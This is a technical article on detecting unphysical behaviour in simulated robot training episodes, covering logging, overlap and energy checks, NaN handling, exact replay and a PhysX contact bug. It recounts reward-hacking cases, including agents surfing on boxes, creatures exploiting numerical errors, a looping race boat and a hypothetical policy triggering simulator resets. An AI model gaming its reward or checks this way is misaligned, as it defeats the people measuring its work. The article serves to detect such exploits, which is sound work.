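# Automated physical-plausibility checks on simulated robot training episodes

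## How simulated training goes wrong and what a plausibility check tests

Engineers who train robots by trial and error usually start in a physics simulator, where a robot can fall repeatedly without breaking anything. The simulator only approximates how bodies move under gravity, motor forces and contact, so a controller trained in it can come to depend on its errors. For example, an arm may pass through a wall, or a leg may speed up without any force to cause it, and the training score rises even though no real robot could move that way. An automated plausibility check is a program that reads the record of a simulated run, measures quantities such as overlap between bodies, energy and joint speed, and flags the run if any of them exceeds what physics or the hardware permits.

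### The training loop

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. The program being trained is called the policy. It is usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to an action, such as a torque or a target angle for each joint. The simulator applies that action for one control step, which it divides into several shorter physics steps, typically of 2 to 5 milliseconds each. At every physics step, it finds which bodies touch, computes the forces on them, and updates their speeds and positions. A reward function then computes a number from the resulting state, for instance the distance the robot has moved forward.

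This repeats until the robot fails, finishes or runs out of time. The run from reset to end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards (usually with later rewards discounted) is the return. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a better return than expected more probable. Unless the reward includes a plausibility term, the robot gets the same reward for a metre gained by walking as for a metre gained because a foot sank into the floor and shot out again.

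Simulator errors are dangerous because training involves so many episodes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the default model for OpenAI's game-playing agents took 132.3 million episodes, over 34 hours, to reach the fourth of six stages of skill. Suppose clumsy early behaviour triggers a simulator error that raises the reward once in a million episodes. An engineer who watches a few hundred episodes will almost certainly never see it. A run of 132.3 million episodes will trigger it about 130 times, and each occurrence can make the actions that caused it a little more likely, so that the next one comes sooner. This is a simplification, since the effect of one lucky episode can easily be lost in a large batch, but it explains why a simulator can look fine in every manual test and still fail under training.

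People also leave many constraints unstated when they build these worlds. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, points out that human players respect these constraints out of common sense and physical intuition, so designers never write them down. The training algorithm is bound only by the constraints in the code.

These failures date back to at least 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how he got swimmers that twitched small body parts so fast that numerical errors accumulated and propelled them. His jumpers exploited a collision bug by knocking two of their own corners together, which popped them into the air.

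### How a simulator handles contact

Real solids stop each other at their surfaces, but a simulator can't reproduce this exactly because it moves bodies in small jumps. A hand that travels at 2 m/s covers 8 mm in a 4-millisecond physics step, so if the table was 3 mm away when the step began, a naive program would leave the hand 5 mm inside the table. Engines look ahead to some extent. PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, by default starts to generate contact points while two shapes are still 4 cm apart, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. Some overlap still happens, and its size is called the penetration depth. The contact solver computes the forces or impulses that keep bodies apart. When it pushes overlapping bodies apart, the process is called depenetration.

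Physics engines differ in how abruptly they push overlapping objects apart. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, treats contact as soft. A small overlap is a normal part of its model, and the solver removes it over several physics steps. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter justifies this by noting that all real materials deform a little and that the parts of a robot that touch things are often soft by design. PhysX normally treats contact as hard and tries to remove the whole overlap in a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Clearing a 20 mm overlap in a 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5 m/s. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* covers the result under the heading "Overlapping objects explode" and recommends capping the depenetration speed, with 3.0 as an example value.

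In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often physics engines throw a resting object. They placed a simulated can in 300 resting poses inside a basket, with no robot in the scene, and counted a throw if the can reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm. PhysX, with the settings of the RoboTwin robot benchmark, threw the can in 91% of poses, while MuJoCo, with its default time constant of 20 milliseconds, threw it in 5%. The settings mattered as much as the engine. MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of poses with a time constant of 8 milliseconds, and PhysX threw it in none when depenetration speed was capped at 0.1 m/s.

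When a falling ball squashes a soft contact and bounces, the push mostly returns the ball's own energy. When the overlap comes from something else, such as too long a physics step, the push adds new energy, and a body that can create such overlap at will can use that energy to move. Lehman and colleagues describe a project on evolved soft robots in which this happened. The simulator set its step length by the number of cells in the robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, the steps grew long enough for the bottom cells to sink into the ground between steps, and the corrective force made the robots vibrate across the floor at a good speed.

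### The agents that surfed on boxes

The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues is probably the best-documented case from reinforcement learning. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a MuJoCo world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each agent was a sphere that could move along the floor, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. An episode lasted 240 timesteps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, a reward with no terms for boxes or ramps gave the hiders +1 at every timestep when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite.

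As Dharna and colleagues retell it, early versions of the experiment had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. The game then developed much as they had hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. The hiders soon responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

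The researchers thought this was the last stage, but after 380 million total episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the movement action applied a force to the agent's own body whether or not the agent was on the ground. On the floor, that force is a reasonable substitute for legs or wheels. When the agent stands on a box and grips it, the force moves the box too, as if a person standing in a cart could pull it along by its handle. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before they built anything.

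Baker and colleagues list the surfing among inaccuracies in the design of the environment. By their explanation, MuJoCo computed the right motion from the forces it received, and the fault lay in an action that supplied a force with nothing to push against. Dharna and colleagues describe the surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, which therefore seems slightly wrong.

The cause of surfing affects which checks can detect it. Bodies need not overlap during a surf, so an overlap check finds nothing. Energy also balances, because the agent's actuator does the work. Momentum is not conserved, since the agent and box speed up together although no outside body pushes them. A momentum check would need care to avoid flagging ordinary movement, because an agent rolling across the floor in this world moves by the same unsupported force. A useful check would test whether an agent is touching the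 ground when it pushes.

The hiders also exploited the simulator. They pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, and it went through the wall and out of the play area. An overlap check would have been much more likely to catch this exploit.

### Three kinds of violation

Plausibility checks test for violations of physical law, the hardware's limits, and the simulator's own constraints. These are worth separating mainly because the limits come from different sources.

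Checks against physical law cover energy and momentum. The usual measure for energy is the energy residual, which is the gain in mechanical energy minus the work done by the actuators and outside forces. Sims's twitching swimmers would have had a large residual. In an exact simulation the residual never rises above zero, but numerical error can push it slightly higher, so the limit is set just above zero to allow for that error.

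Hardware limits are separate from physical laws because a motion can obey every law of physics and still be beyond the robot. Suppose the joint in the simulated model can turn at 30 radians per second, but the motor on the real arm can reach only 10. A policy that turns the joint at 25 doesn't create energy or pass the arm through any objects, but it will fail on the real arm. Someone has to look up the motor's limit in its data sheet.

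The solver is supposed to maintain the simulator's own constraints, which keep bodies apart and joints together, but it meets them only approximately. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that the PhysX solver goes over all the contacts and joints a set number of times per step (by default four passes for position and one for velocity), and that more passes give more accurate results. The same chapter warns that large forces at a jointed body's resonant frequency can keep increasing its speed until the solver fails to hold the joints together. A plausibility check should allow some overlap between bodies, at least under soft contact, where a box at rest on a table sits slightly inside the table. How much overlap to allow depends on the engine, its settings and how depth is measured.

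A single event often breaks more than one limit. The vibrating soft robots sank into the ground, which violates a constraint, and gained energy from it, which violates physical law. This gives the builder of a check two independent chances to catch the same behaviour.

Plenty of bad behaviour falls outside what a plausibility check tests. Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the environment from flaws in the reward. Their standard example of a flawed reward is a boat-racing game in which the boat circled a lagoon forever, knocking over targets that kept reappearing. It outscored human players by 20% on average without finishing the course. They also describe a simulated humanoid that fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air. The researchers had not expected that, but it isn't obviously impossible, so flagging it merely for being odd would be a mistake. The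 way to fix such behaviour is to improve the reward or change the task.

### Glitches and exploits

A violation in the record may be a glitch or an exploit. A glitch is a simulator error that the policy did not learn to produce, whereas an exploit is unphysical behaviour that the policy learned because it raises the return.

Zhou and colleagues describe a glitch in a RoboTwin task, where a model called LingBot-VA placed a can inside a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it, and the can flew out. The benchmark recorded a failure even though the model had placed the can correctly. They call this kind of ejection a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for. They traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which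 made the engine report an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall when the two were not touching. Of the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, 22 failed on this task, and 16 of those contained an ejection. Scripts are not trained to maximise return, so these ejections cannot be learned behaviour.

Box surfing, by contrast, appeared late in training, required a sequence of steps (fetch the box, climb the ramp, mount, grab, push), and helped the seekers win.

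A glitch can become an exploit during training. On the same can task, Zhou and colleagues found 16 successful LingBot-VA episodes with an artifact, and they note that an ejected can may land back in the basket. If a reinforcement learning run rewarded episodes like these, it would reinforce whatever way of releasing the can tended to produce that outcome. A glitch in a training environment therefore deserves attention even while it still lowers the policy's reward. Showing that a policy has learned a violation takes evidence from many episodes, particularly on whether the violation is associated with higher returns.

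### What a check produces

For each episode, a check computes a number and flags the episode if that number exceeds a limit. The number is normally the worst value of some quantity over all the physics steps, such as the greatest penetration depth in millimetres, or a total, such as the energy residual summed over the episode. The worst value is often the better choice for contact problems, since the can's launch took one step out of thousands and would barely have changed an average.

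Zhou and colleagues' auditing tool, SimuGuard, makes a comparison of this kind. When an object starts to move abruptly at a contact, the tool divides the object's peak speed over the next 0.1 seconds by √(2gΔz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and Δz is the height the object dropped before the peak. This is the speed the object would have gained by falling freely through that height. A ratio below 1.5 counts as an ordinary fall. The can would have to fall nearly 25 metres to reach 22 m/s. If it had dropped 10 cm, free fall would give it a speed of 1.4 m/s, and the ratio would be about 16.

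A flag means only that a number went over a limit. SimuGuard compares speeds and does not compute the work done on the object, so its makers treat human review of the flagged clips as the final standard. It makes sense to store the number with the flag. A limit that is too strict will mark legitimate fast motion as unphysical, and if the numbers are stored, an engineer can change the limit and recount the flags without rerunning the simulations.

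## Recording an episode so that it can be checked

A check can use only the data a recorder has saved. The simulator overwrites much of the data a check needs after a single physics step, so the timing of the log matters as much as its contents.

### What to log

Just before every physics step, SimuGuard, the auditing tool by Zhou and colleagues, saves the actuation the controller is about to apply. In PhysX, this is the target and force of each joint's drive. In MuJoCo, it is the control inputs, any outside forces, and the poses of bodies that the program moves directly. Just after the step, SimuGuard saves the contacts and the position, orientation and velocity of every body. It merges the contacts between each pair of bodies and keeps the penetration depth and impulse (force multiplied by time) for each pair.

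A training log should also include the torque that each joint applied. A policy often sends a target angle and holds it for a whole control step, while the joint's controller computes a new torque at every physics step from the remaining error. Without a record of those torques, nobody can work out later how much energy the motors supplied.

Some things need to be saved only once per episode: the seed, the solver settings, the length of the physics step, the masses, and each joint's range, top speed and torque limit. Many training programs vary masses and friction between episodes to make the policy more robust, so one copy of the robot's model file does not record the values used in each episode. The log should also include the physics engine's version. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX 5.3.1 reported the false overlaps that caused the flying cans, and that the threshold used in version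 5.4.0 removed them.

Contact lists include bodies that aren't touching. PhysX lists pairs that are merely close, and MuJoCo lists some contacts that it then leaves out of the force computation. According to its documentation, MuJoCo Warp, the version for NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), also creates an entry for every pair of shapes that a collision sensor monitors, whether or not they collide. The log should therefore keep each contact's signed distance and, if the simulator has one, the field that marks the contact as excluded.

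MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter explains another possible recording error. The step function finds contacts and computes forces for the current state, then moves the bodies, so a recorder that reads everything after the call gets new positions with old contacts. The energy values are also old, since MuJoCo computes them before moving the bodies. The mismatch can be large, because a can flying at 22 m/s covers nearly 9 cm in 4 milliseconds. The simplest fix is to pair each contact list with the positions from one step earlier.

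### Why the log needs every physics step

Logging once per control step can miss events that last a single physics step, though it is convenient because the training code already handles the observations at that point. In LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, one action spans 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds, so a log with one entry per action has a 4% chance of containing any given one-step event. Video can also miss these events, because at 30 frames per second, about eight physics steps of 4 milliseconds pass between frames.

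Zhou and colleagues describe a can that was ejected from a basket after LingBot-VA placed it there. In the step before the ejection, the contact report did not list the two colliding pieces of can and basket. One step later, it gave an overlap of 27.5 mm, and the can was already on its way out. A coarse log would still show the can in flight, so a speed check might flag the episode, but the log would omit the overlap that launched the can, and a reviewer could easily blame the gripper.

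Vibration can be missing entirely from a log that records only the steps at which the policy acts. If a joint reverses direction at every physics step and the policy acts every tenth step, the log always records the joint at the same point in its cycle, so the recorded angle never changes. In such a log, the joints of Sims's twitching swimmers could have looked almost still while the swimmers moved quickly through the water.

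### How much space it takes

Consider a four-legged robot made of a trunk and three segments per leg, 13 bodies in all. Each body needs 13 numbers: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rate of rotation. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to

13 × 13 × 4 = 676 bytes per physics step.

A 20-second episode at 4 milliseconds per step has 5,000 steps and takes up only 3.4 MB. But reinforcement learning on a GPU commonly runs thousands of environments (copies of the same simulated world) in parallel, and 4,096 of them produce about 14 GB for the same 20 seconds, not counting contacts or torques. At 3.4 MB per episode, a full log of the 132.3 million episodes in the hide-and-seek run would have taken up about 450 terabytes.

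It is more practical to compute the measures on the GPU and keep only the worst values. For example, after each physics step the program compares the current penetration depth with the greatest depth so far in that environment, and stores the larger one with its step number. Ten such measures take 80 bytes per environment, or about a third of a megabyte for all 4,096. The energy residual needs a running sum as well as a maximum. Keeping this work on the GPU also saves time. MuJoCo's documentation advises against copying data from the GPU to the main processor at every step, because copying makes the two wait for each other.

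From a maximum, the engineer can learn that something happened at step 3,112 but little about what it was. Each environment can therefore also keep a short rolling buffer of recent states, in which each new state replaces the oldest. A buffer of 100 states covers 0.4 seconds and takes about 277 MB of GPU memory for all 4,096 environments. The program copies an environment's buffer to disk only when a check flags that environment. It should wait perhaps 50 steps before copying, so that the saved clip has 0.2 seconds on each side of the event. If one environment in a hundred is flagged, the clips take under 3 MB.

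*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for training robots on MuJoCo Warp, which already includes such a buffer. The framework's *NaN Guard* page describes an optional tool that keeps the last 100 states by default. When an invalid number appears, the tool writes the states of up to five affected environments to disk together with the robot model, and an engineer can then step through them in a 3D viewer. To support plausibility checks, it would need other triggers and would have to save contacts as well. It also stops after its first dump, which suits debugging, so it would miss every later violation.

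An engineer cannot compute a new measure from running maxima afterwards, so it is worth also saving a small random sample of complete episodes to try new checks on. Saving one episode in a thousand takes about 14 MB per 4,096 episodes.

### When the numbers blow up

Sometimes a simulation fails so badly that its values become enormous or stop being numbers. Dividing zero by zero, for example, gives NaN ("not a number"), and arithmetic on a NaN normally gives another NaN. One bad contact can spread NaNs through a robot's whole state within a step or two.

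A naive threshold check misses NaN values because, under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. If the penetration depth is NaN, a check for depths greater than 10 mm finds no violation and passes the episode. Running maxima can also miss NaN, because some maximum functions ignore it and return the other value. The program should test for invalid values first, at every physics step, and count them as violations in their own right.

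Simulators can also remove the evidence themselves. At every step, MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations, and if any value is invalid or too large, it resets the simulation and continues. The reset returns the robot to the model's reference pose and sets its velocities, its controls and the simulated clock to zero. The training code may not detect the reset, because the state it receives is valid.

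Suppose a walking robot is about to fall when a hard contact drives one of its speeds past the limit. One step later, the reset has returned it to its reference pose, which for many robots is standing. If reward is given for staying upright and the environment keeps its own count of control steps, the robot keeps collecting reward in what looks like the same episode. If a policy learned to trigger the reset whenever the robot stumbled, the exploit would leave no NaN in the log and no overlap after the reset.

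MuJoCo keeps a counter for each type of warning, usually with the index of the part of the model that caused it, but a reset clears all the counters. It prints the warning text only the first time a type occurs. A recorder that reads the counters only at the end of an episode will miss any warnings that came before an automatic reset. The recorder should read the counters at every physics step and keep its own totals. The simulation clock is the safest signal of a reset, since it should never run backwards within an episode.

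For MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo, mjlab supplies its own NaN test, which ends the affected episode, resets that environment and counts the event in the training metrics. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* calls this a band-aid. If the NaN appears whenever the robot grasps an object, every attempt at a grasp ends the episode, and the policy never learns to grasp. An engineer who switches between versions of an engine shouldn't assume that invalid values have the same effect in both. They can check in a minute by writing a NaN into one joint's velocity, advancing one step, and looking at the pose and the simulation clock.

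MuJoCo Warp can also go wrong without producing any NaN. It reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts and constraints, and MuJoCo describes the behaviour beyond that limit as undefined. If the simulator drops the contact between a foot and the floor, the foot can sink without appearing in the contact list, so an overlap check that reads the list will miss it. MuJoCo Warp prints a warning about overflows by default, but an engineer may have turned it off because the printing can slow large runs badly. With the warning off, it still marks overflows separately for each environment, but it clears the marks at a reset, so the recorder has to read them just before the reset.

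PhysX may record evidence of a simulation error in a text log. In *Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData*, a 2023 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted a log with the warning "Invalid PhysX transform detected" for successive wheels of a simulated car. According to the reply, these warnings appear when the simulation returns NaN, most likely because of bad input values. The text log is therefore worth saving with the episode and searching for such warnings.

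### Two optional diagnostics in MuJoCo

Two further quantities are worth recording, though MuJoCo doesn't compute them by default. The first is the kinetic and potential energy at each step. According to MuJoCo's documentation, instability generally comes with rising energy. Total energy stays constant only in a system without contacts, joint limits, motors or friction, so for a working robot these values can be used in an energy check but are weak evidence by themselves.

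The second compares forward and inverse dynamics. In the forward direction, MuJoCo takes the forces on the robot and finds its acceleration, using a solver that improves its answer over several passes. In the inverse direction, it takes that acceleration and computes, with an exact formula, the force that must have produced it. If the solver has finished its job, this equals the force that went in:

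inverse force = applied joint forces + outside forces converted to joint forces + actuator forces.

MuJoCo reports the difference as two numbers, one for joint forces and one for constraint forces. A large difference means the solver stopped too early and the motion it computed is unreliable. The box-surfing seekers would presumably have passed this test, because a small difference means only that the solver solved the problem it was given.

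### Recording without changing the run

A recorder may change the episode it is meant to document, for instance by triggering an extra computation between simulation steps. SimuGuard avoids this by wrapping the simulator's step function without changing the policy or the benchmark's code. Zhou and colleagues tested it by running the same episodes with the recorder on and off. The trajectories of all 59 tracked objects in RoboTwin were identical in both cases, as were those of 26 bodies in RoboDojo, a second PhysX benchmark.

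The main drawback of recording is the time it takes. In SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin uses, recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each step, which covers 4 milliseconds of simulated time. An episode of 5,000 steps therefore takes 38 to 58 seconds longer to run. In LIBERO, the recorder adds 2.8 milliseconds per step, which makes runs 23% longer. In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, it adds 6.9 to 18.4 milliseconds per step, but this is only 3 to 7% of an episode's running time, presumably because each step involves so much other computation.

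The added recording time is acceptable for a benchmark of a few thousand episodes but far too long for training. Recording 4,096 episodes of 20 seconds one after another at the SAPIEN rate would add 43 to 66 hours.

### Replaying an episode exactly

If a simulator always gives the same result from the same inputs, the recorder can save much less. For the four-legged robot, with 12 joints and one 4-byte command per joint, recording only the actuation takes 48 bytes per step instead of 676. Anyone who wants the poses and contacts can run the episode again with full logging.

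SimuGuard replays an episode by rebuilding the scene from its seed in a fresh process and applying the recorded actuation from the first physics step. It never starts from a state saved mid-episode, because PhysX keeps information about current contacts that its interface cannot restore. When Zhou and colleagues restored a state in SAPIEN while bodies were touching, the new trajectory drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres. MuJoCo can resume mid-episode, but only if the saved state includes the solver's warm start, which is the accelerations from the previous step that the solver uses as a first guess.

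The seed and the actuation are often not enough to replay an episode exactly, because benchmark code writes values into the simulation between steps. For example, one fixture in the RoboCasa household benchmark sets the joint of its own door, and the software under LIBERO recomputes the dynamics before each step, which overwrites the warm start. Zhou and colleagues record such values and write them back during the replay. All 400 LIBERO episodes replayed with the recorded warm start matched their recordings in every number, while none of the 33 replayed without it did. LIBERO also places some furniture with a random generator that the seed does not control, so SimuGuard has to restore the recorded positions before the replay starts.

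Values outside the physics can also change the result. RoboTwin's success test uses the commanded gripper opening, which is not part of the physical state. When Zhou and colleagues left this value out, only 7 of 12 replayed episodes gave the original outcome, but all 12 did when it was included. In their main test on RoboTwin, all 96 failed episodes replayed exactly, over 2.42 million physics steps, and all 25 replayed on another machine did too. Elsewhere, three replays on a cabinet task diverged from their recordings. A replay tool should therefore compare each replay with some saved states and report the first step at which they differ.

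Training on a GPU may make exact replay impossible. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MuJoCo Warp is not deterministic on a GPU, because parallel operations can finish in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. It is deterministic on a CPU, but a rerun there may not match the GPU episode. Zhou and colleagues did replay 13 RoboDojo episodes exactly with PhysX on a GPU, so the problem depends on the engine and perhaps on the scene. Where replay fails, the buffer saved when the flag was raised is the only exact record of the event, so it has to contain the states and contacts, even though the actuation alone would take far less space.

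## Measuring how far bodies overlap

A check can read the penetration depth from the simulator's contact report or compute it independently from the shapes and positions of the bodies. Reading the report takes almost no extra computation, and the report contains the depths that the contact solver used. But the report is sometimes badly wrong, and an independent computation is the most direct way to find that out.

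### Reading the contact report

MuJoCo and PhysX both give each contact a signed distance, which is positive when there is a gap and negative when the bodies overlap. The overlap depth is that distance with its sign reversed, or zero if there is a gap. For each pair of bodies, the check takes the greatest depth among the contacts that the simulator did not exclude and stores it with the bodies' names. The names are needed because a 3 mm overlap is probably harmless between a rubber foot and the floor but may not be between a forearm and the trunk.

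The simulator's contact report covers only the pairs of bodies that the simulator tests. Engineers often switch off collisions between parts of the same robot to save time, and an arm can then swing through the robot's trunk without producing a contact. The report also measures overlap between collision shapes, which are usually simpler than the real parts. In RoboTwin, according to Zhou and colleagues, the can is made of 22 convex pieces and the basket of 54. If a gripper finger's collision shape is 2 mm slimmer than the finger, the report can show no overlap where the real finger would be 2 mm inside the object.

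### Computing the depth from the meshes

The independent method uses meshes, which describe the surface of each part as a set of triangles. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot arm in simulation to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts. They call the moving part the plug and the fixed part the socket. The gap between the two was only 0.5 to 0.6 mm, so even a small overlap could turn an impossible insertion into a success. Their algorithm has five steps:

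1. Sample 1,000 points on the surface of the plug or inside it.
2. Use the poses of both parts to convert the points to the socket's frame, meaning coordinates fixed to the socket.
3. For each point, find the closest point on the socket's surface.
4. If the point lies inside the socket's material, take the distance between the two as its depth.
5. Return the greatest depth.

The conversion in step 2 saves a lot of computation. The socket never moves in its own frame, so the program can prepare its mesh for fast searching once and use the result in every environment and at every simulation step.

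Tang and colleagues used the depth to discard or down-weight episodes during training, with 1 mm as the limit for discarding. Their text defines the weight by the greatest depth, but their table of reward terms gives the mean depth. The greatest depth is the better choice for a reimplementation, because the mean can be small even when some points are deep. If 10 of the 1,000 points are 2 mm deep and the rest are outside the socket, the mean over all the points is only 0.02 mm.

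The computing time depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the socket's mesh has 5,000 triangles. Comparing every point with every triangle takes 5 million comparisons for one pose, or about 20 billion per physics step for 4,096 environments. Sorting the triangles into a tree of nested boxes lets the program skip nearly all of these comparisons.

A signed distance field is faster still. It is a precomputed grid that stores the distance from each cell to the nearest surface, with a negative sign inside the material. The search then becomes a lookup, and 4,096 environments need about 4 million lookups per step. A grid of 0.5 mm cells around a part 100 mm across has 8 million cells and takes up 32 MB, which all the environments can share. The grid rounds off sharp edges, so distances near them are less accurate. Tang and colleagues already do such lookups for their reward, with 1,000 points at every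 timestep in every environment, so the amount of computation is evidently manageable in training.

### What the sample points miss

The greatest depth among the sampled points cannot exceed the greatest depth over the whole plug, so sampling error leads to missed overlaps but not false alarms.

If the overlap covers a fraction f of the plug's surface and the program scatters N points at random over that surface, the chance that every point misses it is

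(1 − f)^N.

With 1,000 points, an overlap that covers 0.1% of the surface goes undetected 37% of the time, and one that covers 0.5% goes undetected less than 1% of the time. On a peg 8 mm wide and 50 mm long, 0.1% of the surface is about 1.4 mm², roughly the size of a corner that has caught on the rim of a hole. Placing some of the points inside the plug makes small surface overlaps harder to detect, because fewer points are left for the surface.

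Adding the corners of the plug's mesh to the sample helps, because when a part with flat faces sinks into a flat surface, its deepest point is always a corner. The program should also run the test in the other direction, with points on the socket and distances to the plug, since a sharp edge of the socket can cut into a flat side of the plug between two sample points. Drawing new points for each episode is a sensible precaution. With a fixed set, the gaps between points stay in the same places throughout training, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

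Overlap with thin parts is harder to detect, because the algorithm measures depth to the closest surface. No point inside a 3 mm wall is more than 1.5 mm from a surface, so a peg that sticks through the wall has a measured depth of at most 1.5 mm, and a limit of 2 mm would never flag it. The depth also falls to zero once the object has passed completely through. A hand that moves 8 mm per step can pass through the wall without overlapping it at any recorded moment. For thin parts, the program should therefore draw a line from each sample point's previous position to its current one, relative to the part, and test whether the line crosses the part's surface. This test would catch the ramp that the hide-and-seek agents pushed through a wall, however deep the overlap was.

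### An overlap that did not exist

The can that shot out of its basket at 22 m/s shows why the contact report is not enough to measure overlap. Zhou and colleagues examined 99 contact artifacts on that task. In the step when the can took off, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. But in the 35 episodes they traced in detail, the two pieces involved were a median of 15 mm apart at the start of the step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it, so it could not have sunk 21.5 mm into the wall. PhysX nevertheless removed the whole reported depth in one step. Removing 21.5 mm that quickly requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s.

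The error is in how PhysX finds the distance between two convex pieces. It uses a standard method called GJK, after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi, which closes in on the answer over several passes. At each pass, the method holds a point, a line segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron, and replaces it with one that gives a shorter distance. A triangle so thin that it is nearly a line causes rounding errors, so the code drops it and continues with one of its edges. In PhysX 5.3.1, the test for such a triangle, with corners a, b and c and lengths in metres, is

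|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³.

The quantity |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area, so the test rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. Even a well-shaped right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm fails. This hardly matters for large objects, but the piece of basket wall in one of the recorded ejections measured only 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

Once the code has dropped a good triangle, the search stops early and returns two points that are not the closest ones. It also skips the test of whether the pieces are near enough to touch. The next stage then measures from the wrong face of one piece, on the side away from the other piece. It therefore reports the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them as the depth of overlap. In this way, the code reported a 27.5 mm overlap for two pieces that were 21 mm apart.

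PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues tested this change in isolation by feeding recorded poses to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. With the old threshold, the code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the new one, it returned none of them, and the depths of four real contacts did not change.

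They then changed the constant in a copy of the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations on 60 seeds per task. Episodes with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a task with stacked bowls. In new runs on five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine. None of the 100 new episodes contained an artifact.

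Updating the simulator may not include the fix, because SAPIEN carries its own copy of PhysX, and its release 3.0.3 still contains version 5.3.1. An engineer who can't replace the engine can reduce the contact offset, the distance at which a shape starts to generate contacts. On the can task, cutting it from 10 mm to 1 mm just before the first ejection left artifacts in 4 of 37 replayed episodes. It worked less well for stacked bowls, where 6 of 12 episodes still had artifacts, because nested bowls have pieces closer together than any offset.

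False depths also have other causes. In RoboDojo, PhysX on a GPU reported a contact about 13 mm deep between a tube and a rack, but PhysX on a CPU found no overlap from the same state. That GPU code doesn't use the GJK threshold. In MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found a mug reported as 242.8 mm inside a plate of a microwave oven, while MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 mm.

### Comparing the report with the motion

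A real overlap can grow only as fast as the bodies move. This gives a cheap test of the contact report that needs no meshes:

growth in depth during a step ≤ relative speed at the contact × length of the step + a small tolerance.

The speed has to be measured at the contact point, since the tip of a rotating bar moves much faster than its centre. It also has to be measured before the solver responds to the overlap. The overlap made the can fly nearly 9 cm in one step, so a speed measured afterwards would wrongly seem to explain the overlap.

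Zhou and colleagues applied a version of this test to 832 events in RoboLab, another benchmark on GPU PhysX. The reported depth was less than 3 mm in 609 events, and deeper but consistent with the motion in 163. In the other 60, it exceeded the motion by more than 2 mm. In one of these, a bottle of salad dressing ended up 30 mm inside a gripper finger after moving 0.1 mm.

A mesh check alone would have missed the flying can, because the can and the basket never overlapped before the ejection. The two methods work best together. If the engine's report shows a deep overlap and the meshes show none, the engine has probably made a false contact. If the meshes overlap and the report is empty, the simulator may have skipped the pair or dropped the contact, or its collision shapes may be too slim. Calling the engine's distance function again is a weaker test than using a separate program. The repeat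 call exposed MuJoCo's error, but PhysX's code still gave the false overlap for two of the four can contacts that Zhou and colleagues rebuilt outside the simulator, even with its stored data from earlier steps cleared.

### How engines respond to real overlap

Real overlaps can push bodies apart just as violently. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 scenes from a published set of hard contact tests. In one, a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX, the overlap reached 32 mm and the light cube left at 63 m/s, which is 4.7 times the speed that free fall could explain. The new threshold made no difference because the overlap was real.

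Zhou and colleagues isolated this response with a stress test that placed a can in 300 poses. Each pose had a random orientation and was within 3 cm horizontally of the can's recorded position, between 3 cm below it and 1 cm above. In 288 poses, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. They simulated each pose for half a second. The removal time below is the initial overlap divided by the speed at which the can left.

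| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver passes | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
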